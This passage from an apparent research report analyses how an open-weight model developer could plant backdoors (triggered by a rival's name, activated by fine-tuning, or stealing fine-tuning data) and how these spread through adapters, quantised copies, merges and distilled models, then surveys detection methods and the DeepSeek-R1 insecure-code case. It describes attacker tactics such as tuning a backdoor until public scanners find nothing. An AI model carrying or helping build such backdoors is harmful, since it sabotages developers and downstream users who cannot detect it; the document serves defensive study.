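Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues built several such models in *Watch Your Steps* (2026). In one experiment, they wanted the model to start mentioning McDonald's in its answers after a customer had fine-tuned it on harmless data. They tried four public datasets on two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Microsoft's Phi-2. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's.

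| Customer's training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

The attacker didn't need to know what data the customer would use. The researchers prepared the models with a single set of general instructions, and using data closer to the customer's did not make the attack stronger. But the attack depended on the customer's training not contradicting the hidden behaviour. When the customer trained on general instructions, the examples contradicted it by giving similar answers without the advertisement, and the behaviour hardly appeared.

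That limitation is serious in the running example because B makes a coding assistant and would train the model on good code, which contradicts a hidden tendency to write worse code. A would have a better chance with behaviour that B's training doesn't cover, perhaps refusing harmless requests, which Gloaguen and colleagues also tested.

A developer can also plant a weakness in the model's safeguards that fine-tuning activates, so that the model then helps with dangerous requests. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, prepared this way, complied with 3.1% of the researchers' harmful test requests before fine-tuning and with between 55.5% and 94.7% afterwards, depending on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards of the normal version, whose compliance rose from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%. A competitor that notices the problem might therefore blame its own training,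 since fine-tuning on harmless data is already known to weaken safeguards.

The prepared models were somewhat less capable than normal ones, and all the models in these two experiments had fewer than 4 billion parameters. The behaviour also appears for every company whose training happens to activate it. A popular base model has thousands of derivatives, so A would harm many companies that don't compete with it. Gloaguen and colleagues showed that they could also make the advertisement depend on a keyword, so in principle a backdoor could stay inactive until a company fine-tunes the model and then respond only to B's name. Like any other backdoor aimed at B, it would have to survive B's training on examples containing that name.

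Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined fine-tuning with a trigger in this way in *Dormant Backdoor*. They report that the model stays close to a clean one before fine-tuning, which then amplifies the backdoor across varied datasets and training methods. Their attacker didn't need to know the customer's task and rehearsed on substitute data. However, the researchers designed the trigger together with the poisoned model, so their result doesn't show that a signal already present in B's software would work as well.

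A company worried about such backdoors has to test the model again after its own training, because it can't rely on the tests it ran when choosing the base model. The new tests have to cover more than the skill the company trained. Someone who fine-tuned Phi-2 on mathematics and then checked only its mathematics could easily miss that two-thirds of its other answers contained an advertisement.

### Stealing the data that B trained on

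A could also use B's fine-tuning to obtain B's data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the provider of a base model could prepare it so that models fine-tuned from it reveal their fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 76.3% of that data. As Gloaguen and colleagues explain, the attacker needs access to the fine-tuned model. If B sells its model as a product, A may get that access by becoming a customer.

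This would harm B without making B's assistant worse. B and its competitors can all download the same base model, so B's advantage comes largely from its own data and training. For a company like Cursor, that data might include carefully selected coding tasks that took months to assemble. A could use those tasks to improve its own assistant, and B would get no customer complaints to alert it.

Theft is also easier to target than sabotage, because A would type the trigger itself and could choose a phrase that nobody else would ever use. B's training would almost certainly not contain that phrase. But A would have to query B's model, perhaps thousands of times, and B could log every request.

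## How a backdoor spreads through copies, merges and distilled models

A's backdoor may spread beyond B. B could publish its own model for others to adapt, volunteers could compress A's model or merge it with others, and a start-up could train a new model on the answers of B's assistant. A can't prevent any of this once it has released the weights, so the backdoor can easily reach people who don't compete with A. How well it survives depends on what each kind of derivative takes from the model it is based on.

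### How large the family trees are

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the descriptions of the 2,556,240 models there in February to work out which models came from which. The resulting network has 685,139 models, including 61,386 base models and four kinds of derivative.

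| Derivative | Number | What its maker does to the parent model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | Adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones alone |
| Fine-tuned model | 243,502 | Trains the parent's weights further |
| Quantised model | 124,908 | Stores the weights less precisely, to save memory |
| Merged model | 14,455 | Combines the weights of several models |

The counts add up to more than the total, so some models apparently fall into more than one category. Wei and colleagues had no category for distilled models.

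Most of a model's descendants can come from a few of its derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Eighteen were direct derivatives, of which 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned models. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, so the other 128 models all descended from those two. A backdoor in the base model would have reached most of its descendants if it had survived in those two models.

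The trees also start from a small number of developers. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, while Meta's share had fallen to 11%. The 151,000 Qwen derivatives mentioned earlier were increasing by roughly 180 to 210 a day in 2026, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were over 300,000, probably because it counts differently. Many of these models have hardly any users, but Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and still found them concentrated on five developers' models.

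Many people download models from someone other than the company that made them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks publishers by their share of downloads of models less than a year old. LM Studio's community account, which mostly repackages other developers' models, came first with 16.4%. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%.

### Copies, adapters and compressed versions

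An unaltered copy has the same weights as the original and therefore the same backdoor, whatever name its publisher gives it.

An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged, so all of A's backdoor is still in the model. The adapter's weights can change the backdoor's effect, however. For instance, if the adapter's maker trains on examples that contain the trigger, the payload may stop appearing, as it can after ordinary fine-tuning. But removing the adapter restores A's original model, including the working backdoor. An adapter can also contain its own backdoor, which affects only the people who load it.

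A backdoor can occupy a very small part of a model. In the Pillar Security and Fujitsu experiment mentioned earlier, it was in the model's built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up using the last few words it has read. A gate then sets how strongly each value affects the model's calculations. The researchers, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, left the table alone and changed only the 32.8 million weights that connect it to the rest of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 0.019% of that model's 176 billion parameters. (Help Net Security described the 0.02% change and the Qwen test as separate experiments, but they were the same one.)

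The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when given a trigger, a meaningless string of characters. The researchers prepared one copy of the model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests. With the trigger, the first copy complied with 47.8% of 115 requests and the second with 64.0% of 50. Without it, the first complied with 0.9% and the second with none. One of the copies also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the clean model, so a user would have had little reason to suspect it.

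Fogel and colleagues call this backdoor persistent because it is part of the saved model. Their main experiments did not test whether it survives fine-tuning. But a company that fine-tunes the rest of the model and leaves the memory frozen would pass on the altered weights unchanged. In DeepSeek's version of the design, developers can also distribute the memory separately, so an outsider could swap in a poisoned one without changing the main model.

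Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to the nearest of a small set of values, often 16 within each block of weights. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral 7B with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. The copy scored 0.998, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Since the copy keeps nearly all of the model's ordinary skills, it probably keeps most backdoors too. But the similarity score doesn't prove this, because changing 0.019% of the weights could add or remove a backdoor while hardly affecting the score.

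A developer can also build a model that misbehaves only after a user compresses it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues did this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), with models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once compressed, for example by writing insecure code. Someone who tested A's published file and then ran a compressed copy would miss this behaviour in testing. They might also blame the compression for any fault they noticed later, since Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on tasks.

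### Merges

Someone who merges models combines their weights arithmetically, without any further training. A common method starts from the base model's weights and adds a fraction of each derivative's changes. For a single weight and two derivatives,

merged weight = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub>(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>) + *λ*<sub>2</sub>(*w*<sub>2</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)

where *w*<sub>0</sub> is the weight in the base model, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the same weight in the two derivatives, and *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> are the fractions. Bin Adil and Aamir report that every mainstream merging method is linear or nearly so.

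Merging two derivatives weakens a backdoor much less if it was in their base model than if it was in only one of them, because merging dilutes only what the two models don't share. Suppose a weight would normally be 0.40 and the backdoor raises it to 0.50. If an outsider planted the backdoor in one derivative and the other is clean, an even merge gives 0.45, which removes half the change. If the developer planted it in the base model, both derivatives start from 0.50. Fine-tuning might move them to 0.51 and 0.48, and the merge then gives 0.495, which keeps almost all of the change.

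Merging therefore offers some protection against an outsider but much less against the original developer. Most published tests concern outsiders. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora et al., 2024) merged backdoored language models with other models, which cut the attack success rate by about 75% on average. *BadMerging* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that ordinary backdoors in image models mostly failed after a merge, but that one designed for merging could control the combined model even if only one parent contained it.

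### Models trained on another model's answers

Researchers call the new model in distillation the *student* and the old one the *teacher*. The student's developer copies none of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can reach the student only through the training examples.

A distilled model can most obviously pick up a backdoor's payload when its training examples contain it. Suppose a start-up trains a model on answers from B's assistant. B's software adds B's name to every request, which triggers the backdoor in the answers that the start-up collects. The start-up sees only its own questions and B's answers, not B's hidden instructions. Its model would therefore learn to write the slightly worse code by default, for everyone and without a trigger. In a related experiment with agents, summarised by Huang and colleagues, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the material that a teacher model encountered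 while producing training examples, and the student model learned to leak data.

A less obvious way is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats, even though the numbers contained no reference to them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

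The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. Let *d* be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. If *d* is small, the teacher's answers differ from the original model's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Now let the student start from the original model and take one small training step, of size *h*, towards the teacher's answers. If the training minimises squared error, its weights move by *hJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*, and

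(student's step) · *d* = *h* |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the questions are about. This argument fails if the student starts from a different model, because weights in the same position then have different functions.

The formula also suggests that a well-made backdoor would spread poorly this way. Such a backdoor barely changes the model's answers when the trigger is absent, so on clean questions *Jd* is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing about it. A secret loyalty that slightly affects many ordinary answers should spread more easily. The cat experiments are closer to that case, because the teacher's trait did not depend on a trigger.

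*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between unrelated models if the questions cover a wide range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a student of A's model might not copy its fault exactly. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common way of training adapters. If that is right, a company that trains all of a student's weights faces less risk.

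### Program code that travels with the weights

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text models on Hugging Face required the user to run code supplied with the weights. They also cite a survey of five model-sharing platforms, which found more than 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically when someone loads the model. Many developers wrongly believed that the setting that allows this only gave access to descriptive information. None of the platforms isolated the code from the rest of the user's computer.

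Fine-tuning cannot remove a fault in this code, because it changes only the weights. Fogel and colleagues note that such backdoors can survive even if someone resets all the weights and retrains the model. Thousands of derivatives on Hugging Face inherit the requirement to run the code. Some download it from the original developer's page instead of including a copy, so that developer could change the code after release unless the user pins the version. This would give A back some of the control it loses by publishing the weights.

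But code spreads less widely than the weights. Many compressed copies use the GGUF format, which other software runs with its own code, so they usually wouldn't include A's code. A distilled model wouldn't need it either.

### Why A can't keep the damage to rivals

A backdoor can affect products that its maker never considered. In *The Ripple Effect* (2025), Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained four older language models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They planted a backdoor in each model that forced one of the two verdicts whenever a chosen word, such as "Trump", appeared. They then adapted the backdoored models to unrelated tasks by freezing their weights and training only a new final layer for each task on clean data.

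One task was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and animals. A version of BERT with a backdoor for negative reviews put 6.09% of normal entries in the animal category, but 99.88% when the researchers replaced the first word of each entry with "Trump". In a grammar test, the same backdoor made the model reject most sentences containing that word. The researchers call these side effects *backdoor complications*.

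Something similar could expose A. Suppose a software company uses A's model to sort customer complaints by subject, and the model puts every complaint that mentions B's assistant under "billing". The company would see both the fault and the word that caused it, while B would learn less from receiving slightly worse code.

This evidence is limited because the models were small text classifiers, and freezing the weights probably gave the backdoor its best chance of affecting the new task. An attacker can also reduce the side effects by training the model on many other tasks at the same time, so that the trigger has no effect on them. *Backdoor Complications* (2026), a later CISPA study of three models and 15 datasets, reports that this works even on tasks the attacker didn't include, while the backdoor remains almost perfectly effective on its target. A could therefore avoid much of the strange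 behaviour, but it still couldn't control whose requests contain B's name.

### Two generations of A's model

Suppose A's backdoor survives B's fine-tuning, and B later publishes a smaller version of its own model to attract developers. Meanwhile, a volunteer has published a compressed copy of A's model, and hospital C has switched to that copy because it runs on cheaper computers.

| User | What it runs | What the backdoor does | Who might notice |
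|---|---|---|---|
| B | Its fine-tuned version of A's model | Makes code worse in most requests | B, which would probably blame its own training |
| C | The volunteer's compressed copy | Very little, unless a file mentions B's assistant | Probably nobody |
| A university | A version of B's small model, fine-tuned for teaching, with B's standard instructions left in | Makes code worse in most requests | Lecturers who check students' code for security |
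| A company that merges models | B's small model combined with another descendant of A's | Stays inactive, because the product has its own name | Somebody who tests it with B's name |
| A start-up | A new model trained on answers from B's assistant | Makes code worse for everyone, without a trigger | The start-up, if it compares its model with others |

The university and the start-up may suffer as much as B does. A gains little from harming either, because the university doesn't compete with A and the start-up's customers might well leave for B. Both are further from A than C is, so A's efforts to spare people who use its model directly wouldn't help them.

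These victims also add to A's risk of exposure. In the earlier example, about 200 affected bystanders were enough to wipe out A's gain. If A's model had as many derivatives as Qwen, the backdoor affected 1% of them (about 1,500), and each again had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing A, the total chance of exposure would be about 14%. This assumes developers several generations down know their model came from A, but many don't.

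### Missing and false records of ancestry

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but it doesn't require this or check that the name is correct. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models there have no recorded parent. Some of those are base models or empty experiments, but others are undeclared derivatives. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that uploaders had left blank more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of reuse.

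The records also get worse with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's documentation was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives had documentation labeled as automatically generated. The university in the example might therefore know that its model came from B but not that B started from A.

Some developers have reasons to hide which model they built on. Cursor left Kimi out of its announcement, and a company that breaks a licence has an even stronger reason. In June 2024, a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another group's model. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the two models' weights. The correlation for unrelated models is usually between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei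 denied the claim, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

Without these records, victims can't easily combine their evidence. In the earlier example, B needed about 900 coding tasks with its name in the prompt and 900 without to have a good chance of detecting the backdoor. Ten companies whose models had the same backdoor could each run 90 tasks of each kind and pool the results, but only if they knew that their models had a common ancestor and thought to test B's name. Alone, each company would see a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

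Most would probably just change models. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of model publishers and users, users described abandoning a model that didn't work and trying another from the many available. When asked what stopped them from tracing a model's ancestry, 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of users said that creators didn't document the base model. People who did check a base model relied on its description and its publisher's reputation rather than examining the model itself. A start-up that gave up on one of A's descendants could easily pick another of them.

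Software can recover some of the missing links. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of known base models, and it correctly identified the parent of all 13 derivatives in a small test. It needs access to the weights, so it can't examine a product like B's that customers reach only through a service. It also can't trace the start-up's model to A's, because distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights.

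## Finding an inherited backdoor and proving who planted it

A company could use software that traces a model's ancestry to learn that its model descends from A's, but not whether A's model contains a backdoor or whether A put one there on purpose. Researchers can find many simple backdoors in small models, often without knowing the trigger, but nobody can yet certify that a large language model is free of backdoors. Most of the evidence about A's intentions would be in A's files.

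### What a valid signature proves

A developer signs a model by calculating a short fingerprint of the file, called a *hash*, and signing the hash with a secret key. The hash changes if anyone alters even one weight, so anyone with the matching public key can check their copy for tampering. Google (2025) argued that signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step would prevent most ways of tampering with it.

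A signature can't reveal a backdoor that A planted before signing the file. NVIDIA says it audits models so that they arrive "as the authors intended without tampering or unexpected behavior". A's backdoored model would arrive exactly as A intended, so only the search for unexpected behaviour could catch the backdoor.

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on October 16. According to Help Net Security, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. B might therefore test A's signed model less thoroughly than an unsigned one.

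On December 1, NVIDIA followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes it as a suite of shared risk definitions, evaluations and further training. General evaluations would probably miss a backdoor triggered by B's name unless the test questions included that name.

A signature could still help B later. If B finds a backdoor in a file that A signed, A can't easily claim that a stranger altered the file after release. Newag made a similar claim when researchers found the locks in its trains. A could still blame a rogue employee, a stolen signing key or poisoned training data.

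### What each kind of search needs

| Approach | What the investigator does | What it needs | Does B have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | Looks for inputs that make the model misbehave | The weights and a lot of computing power | Yes |
| Inspection | Looks for unusual patterns in the weights or internal calculations | The weights, and often examples of clean models | Partly |
| Comparison | Measures where the model differs from a clean one | A clean model, preferably a similar one | Only other developers' models |
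| Monitoring | Watches what the model does in the product | Live traffic | Yes |

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied trigger searches and weight inspection in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations, like B, get their models from someone else and can't see the training data.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes weight inspection as fast and needing little computing power. It worked best on small models when investigators had a reference set to compare them with, and much less well on large, complex ones. Working backwards from a model to find its trigger took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew. The report still calls detecting backdoors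 in large language models an unsolved problem, for which traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

An inherited backdoor is hard to find partly because there are so many possible triggers. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token phrases, and a trigger can also be a topic or a situation with no fixed wording.

### Searching for the trigger

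CSO Online's *Microsoft develops a new scanner to detect hidden backdoors in LLMs* (2026) reported that Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models in February 2026. The scanner doesn't have to try every phrase, because models tend to memorise some of their training data. It gets the model to repeat memorised text, picks out fragments that keep recurring, and ranks them by how they change the model's output and its *attention*, the weight it gives to each part of the input.

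The scanner doesn't need a clean copy of the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor that wrote insecure code, which varies more. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

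How much B should worry about a positive result depends on how suspicious it was beforehand. Let *p* be the probability, before the scan, that the model has a backdoor of a kind the scanner can find. Let *d* be the share of such backdoors it finds and *f* the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Then

probability that a flagged model has a backdoor = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The tests put *d* at about 0.88 but reveal little about *f*, because even a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. Suppose *f* is 5%. If a model-sharing site scans every upload and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged models contain one. If B already sees a 10% chance that A sabotaged its model, a flag raises that estimate to about 66%, while a clean result lowers it to about 1.4%.

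The clean result is less reassuring than it looks, because A could run published detection methods on its own model before release and keep changing the backdoor until they found nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner may miss a trigger if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to close variants of it. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, and other researchers found only weak signs of such memorisation in their own backdoored model.

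Unlike most investigators, B can guess the trigger, because A's backdoor has to respond to something in B's own software. B can list the candidates, such as its name, each part of its system prompt and each of its tools, and run the same tasks with and without each one. Detecting a rise in security holes from 8% to 12% takes about 900 tasks with the candidate and 900 without, as before. If B tests 20 candidates, the usual statistical standard would produce one false alarm on average, so B needs a stricter standard, which raises the number to about 1,700 tasks with each candidate and 1,700 without.

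If B removes the candidate signals one at a time from its full prompt, it can catch a trigger that requires several of them at once. It would miss a trigger that any one of several signals can set off, because the remaining signals would keep the backdoor active. To catch that kind, B would have to remove all the candidates and then add each one back on its own.

B also needs to repeat its tests after fine-tuning, partly because of dormant backdoors. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patronus* that fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs, which defeats detectors that rely on output patterns identified beforehand. They instead search for triggers that still work after the weights change. Across 15 language models and 10 tasks, they detected at least 98.7% of backdoors. B would also need to know how often the method flags clean models, which that figure doesn't measure.

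### Reading the weights and internal calculations

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger without running the model and without any data or examples of poisoned models. On two small models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When an attacker trained the model to hide from the method, the overall ranking failed, although the trigger still ranked first in some part of each of the eight models tested. The larger of the two small models has about 360 million parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has nearly 3,000 times as many.

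Investigators can also examine a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates while handling a request. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes *linear probes*, simple classifiers that used activations to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal case picked at random, the probes scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes did this without being trained on the trigger.

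This approach suits B because its customers would trigger the backdoor in everyday use. B could run a probe on live traffic and look for requests that stand out. But the researchers tested the probes on models built for the purpose, whose misbehaviour was obvious. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly worse code might be much harder to detect.

### Comparing the model with a substitute

The simplest way to find what A added would be to compare its model with a version from before the backdoor, but only A could have one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make a substitute in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take a public model that they assume is clean, the *anchor*, and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble the suspect model's. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns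 the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

They then run both models on new prompts. For a prompt *x*,

score(*x*) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> [ 1 − cos( *r*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*), *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) ) ]

where *r*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) and *s*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) are the activations of the fine-tuned anchor and the suspect in layer *l*. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations are proportional, so a high score marks a prompt that the suspect processes in a way the anchor didn't learn.

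One of their suspect models had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort to users who were obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many subjects. A group that mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above normal, even though its prompts didn't show the obsession that triggers the backdoor. That score would have given an investigator who knew nothing about the backdoor a strong clue to its subject.

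The table shows scores for several suspects, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Anything above about 1.6 is in the top 5%.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that meet the condition | Similar prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to people who say they work for the US government | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Produces a hostile message after a code word | 14.93 | 6.06 |
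| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The policy-advice backdoor had the lowest score of the eight backdoors they tested. It needed two conditions at once, as A's might.

This method is promising for B because the anchor can come from another developer. But two developers' models also differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors, particularly in how they refuse requests, and those differences raise the scores. B would have to keep its name and system prompt out of the prompts it uses for matching, or the anchor would learn the backdoor as well. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger models.

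Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method and concluded that an attacker couldn't do so without weakening the backdoor. In one attempt, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. A might accept a 48% success rate if it only wanted B's code to be slightly worse on average. But the backdoor also responded to 8% of the prompts that should not have set it off, which A would mind more.

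In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) test for a backdoor by checking whether a model learns a new one more easily than a clean model does. They train both models on an artificial trigger and compare their errors over the first few steps. The test needs a clean model for comparison, and one from another developer might learn the trigger at a different speed for reasons unrelated to backdoors. The researchers showed that an existing backdoor made a new one easier to learn in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, but did not measure how often the test is wrong.

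B could try to clean the model without diagnosing it first. Rachapudi and colleagues add extra material and then make the model forget it, much as Huang and colleagues did with a second backdoor. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this cut the attack success rate from at least 93% to below 1%. The cleaning step requires good training data but no clean model. Cleaning could destroy evidence, so B should keep an untouched copy. Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure a cleaned model is completely clean.

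### Watching the model at work

Companies often put a separate *guardrail* model between an AI agent and the outside world to block dangerous actions. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrails and one method that inspects weights against their backdoored agents, and all five failed to detect or prevent the attacks. The agents leaked data through tools they had permission to use, so each action looked suspicious only to someone who understood the task. A guardrail would have even less evidence of an attack if the payload were a missing security check in otherwise good code.

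Cloud companies also test models before offering them to customers. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, Microsoft put DeepSeek-R1 through security reviews and *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action and tells customers to decide which model providers to trust. Audits have also missed a narrow secret loyalty, such as the one Lamerton and Roger trained, when the auditors could only question the model and didn't know whom it served.

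### Backdoors that no practical test could find

Better tools might close some of these gaps, but certain backdoors would escape any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for some classifiers. A saboteur who holds a secret key can change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

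Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier and *h*′ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient test *D*,

| Pr[ *D*(*h*) = "backdoored" ] − Pr[ *D*(*h*′) = "backdoored" ] | ≤ *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* sets the strength of the cryptography, and *ε* shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*, so no test that runs in a reasonable time does noticeably better than guessing.

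"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to backdoor any classifier, as long as secure digital signatures exist. The altered classifier changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Someone who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the original and altered classifiers differ. But someone who can read the weights might recognise the part that checks signatures.

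Their other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to much simpler models, in which training adjusts only the last layer and the earlier weights stay at random values. In one type, the *random Fourier features* model, the saboteur draws the random values from a slightly different distribution that conceals a secret direction, then trains the model as usual. Moving an input a little way in that direction changes the model's answer.

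Detecting the change would require solving a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it, because one that did would also solve hard problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The researchers proved a related result for networks with a single layer of random units, assuming that a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

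The proof that covers the weights doesn't extend to language models like A's. Developers of language models train all the layers, so the finished weights are not random draws from a known distribution. The proof also assumes that nobody can produce the trigger without the key, but B's software would supply A's trigger automatically. Cryptography can't prevent B from running its own product and measuring the damage.

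*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) builds a backdoor into the kind of network that language models use. An investigator with the weights still can't work out which input triggers it, but might notice that something unusual is there. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the earlier theory to language models. Its method uses cryptography to scramble the network, which a developer who published the network would have to explain.

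Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their proofs require the correct answers to follow fairly simple mathematical patterns, and it is not obvious that good program code does.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

If B finds that certain words make A's model write worse code, it would still have to show that A intended this. The security company CrowdStrike encountered this problem when it tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published the results in November 2025 as *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software*.

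The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so any filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the answers. They paired 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who or what the code was for, and gave the model each combination five times. Another AI model judged how secure the code was.

When CrowdStrike's researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of its answers had serious security flaws, compared with 19% when they gave no such description. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the figures give 43%. The model also built a website for a Uyghur community group without any check on who was logging in. A similar website for a football fan club had less severe faults.

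The size of the Tibet effect is uncertain. Each description produced 250 answers, and by a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a rise that large about 1.5% of the time, or for about two of the 120 descriptions. CrowdStrike's case is stronger because the problem appeared with several subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to establish why DeepSeek's model wrote insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained it specifically to do so. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain political subjects as a result. This negativity may then have spread by accident to the model's programming. Researchers call such unintended spread *emergent misalignment*.

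There are other innocent explanations. The training data may have contained worse code alongside mentions of Tibet, or an unfamiliar setting may have led the model to write less secure code. Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem in *natural trojans*, which are weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these like a planted backdoor.

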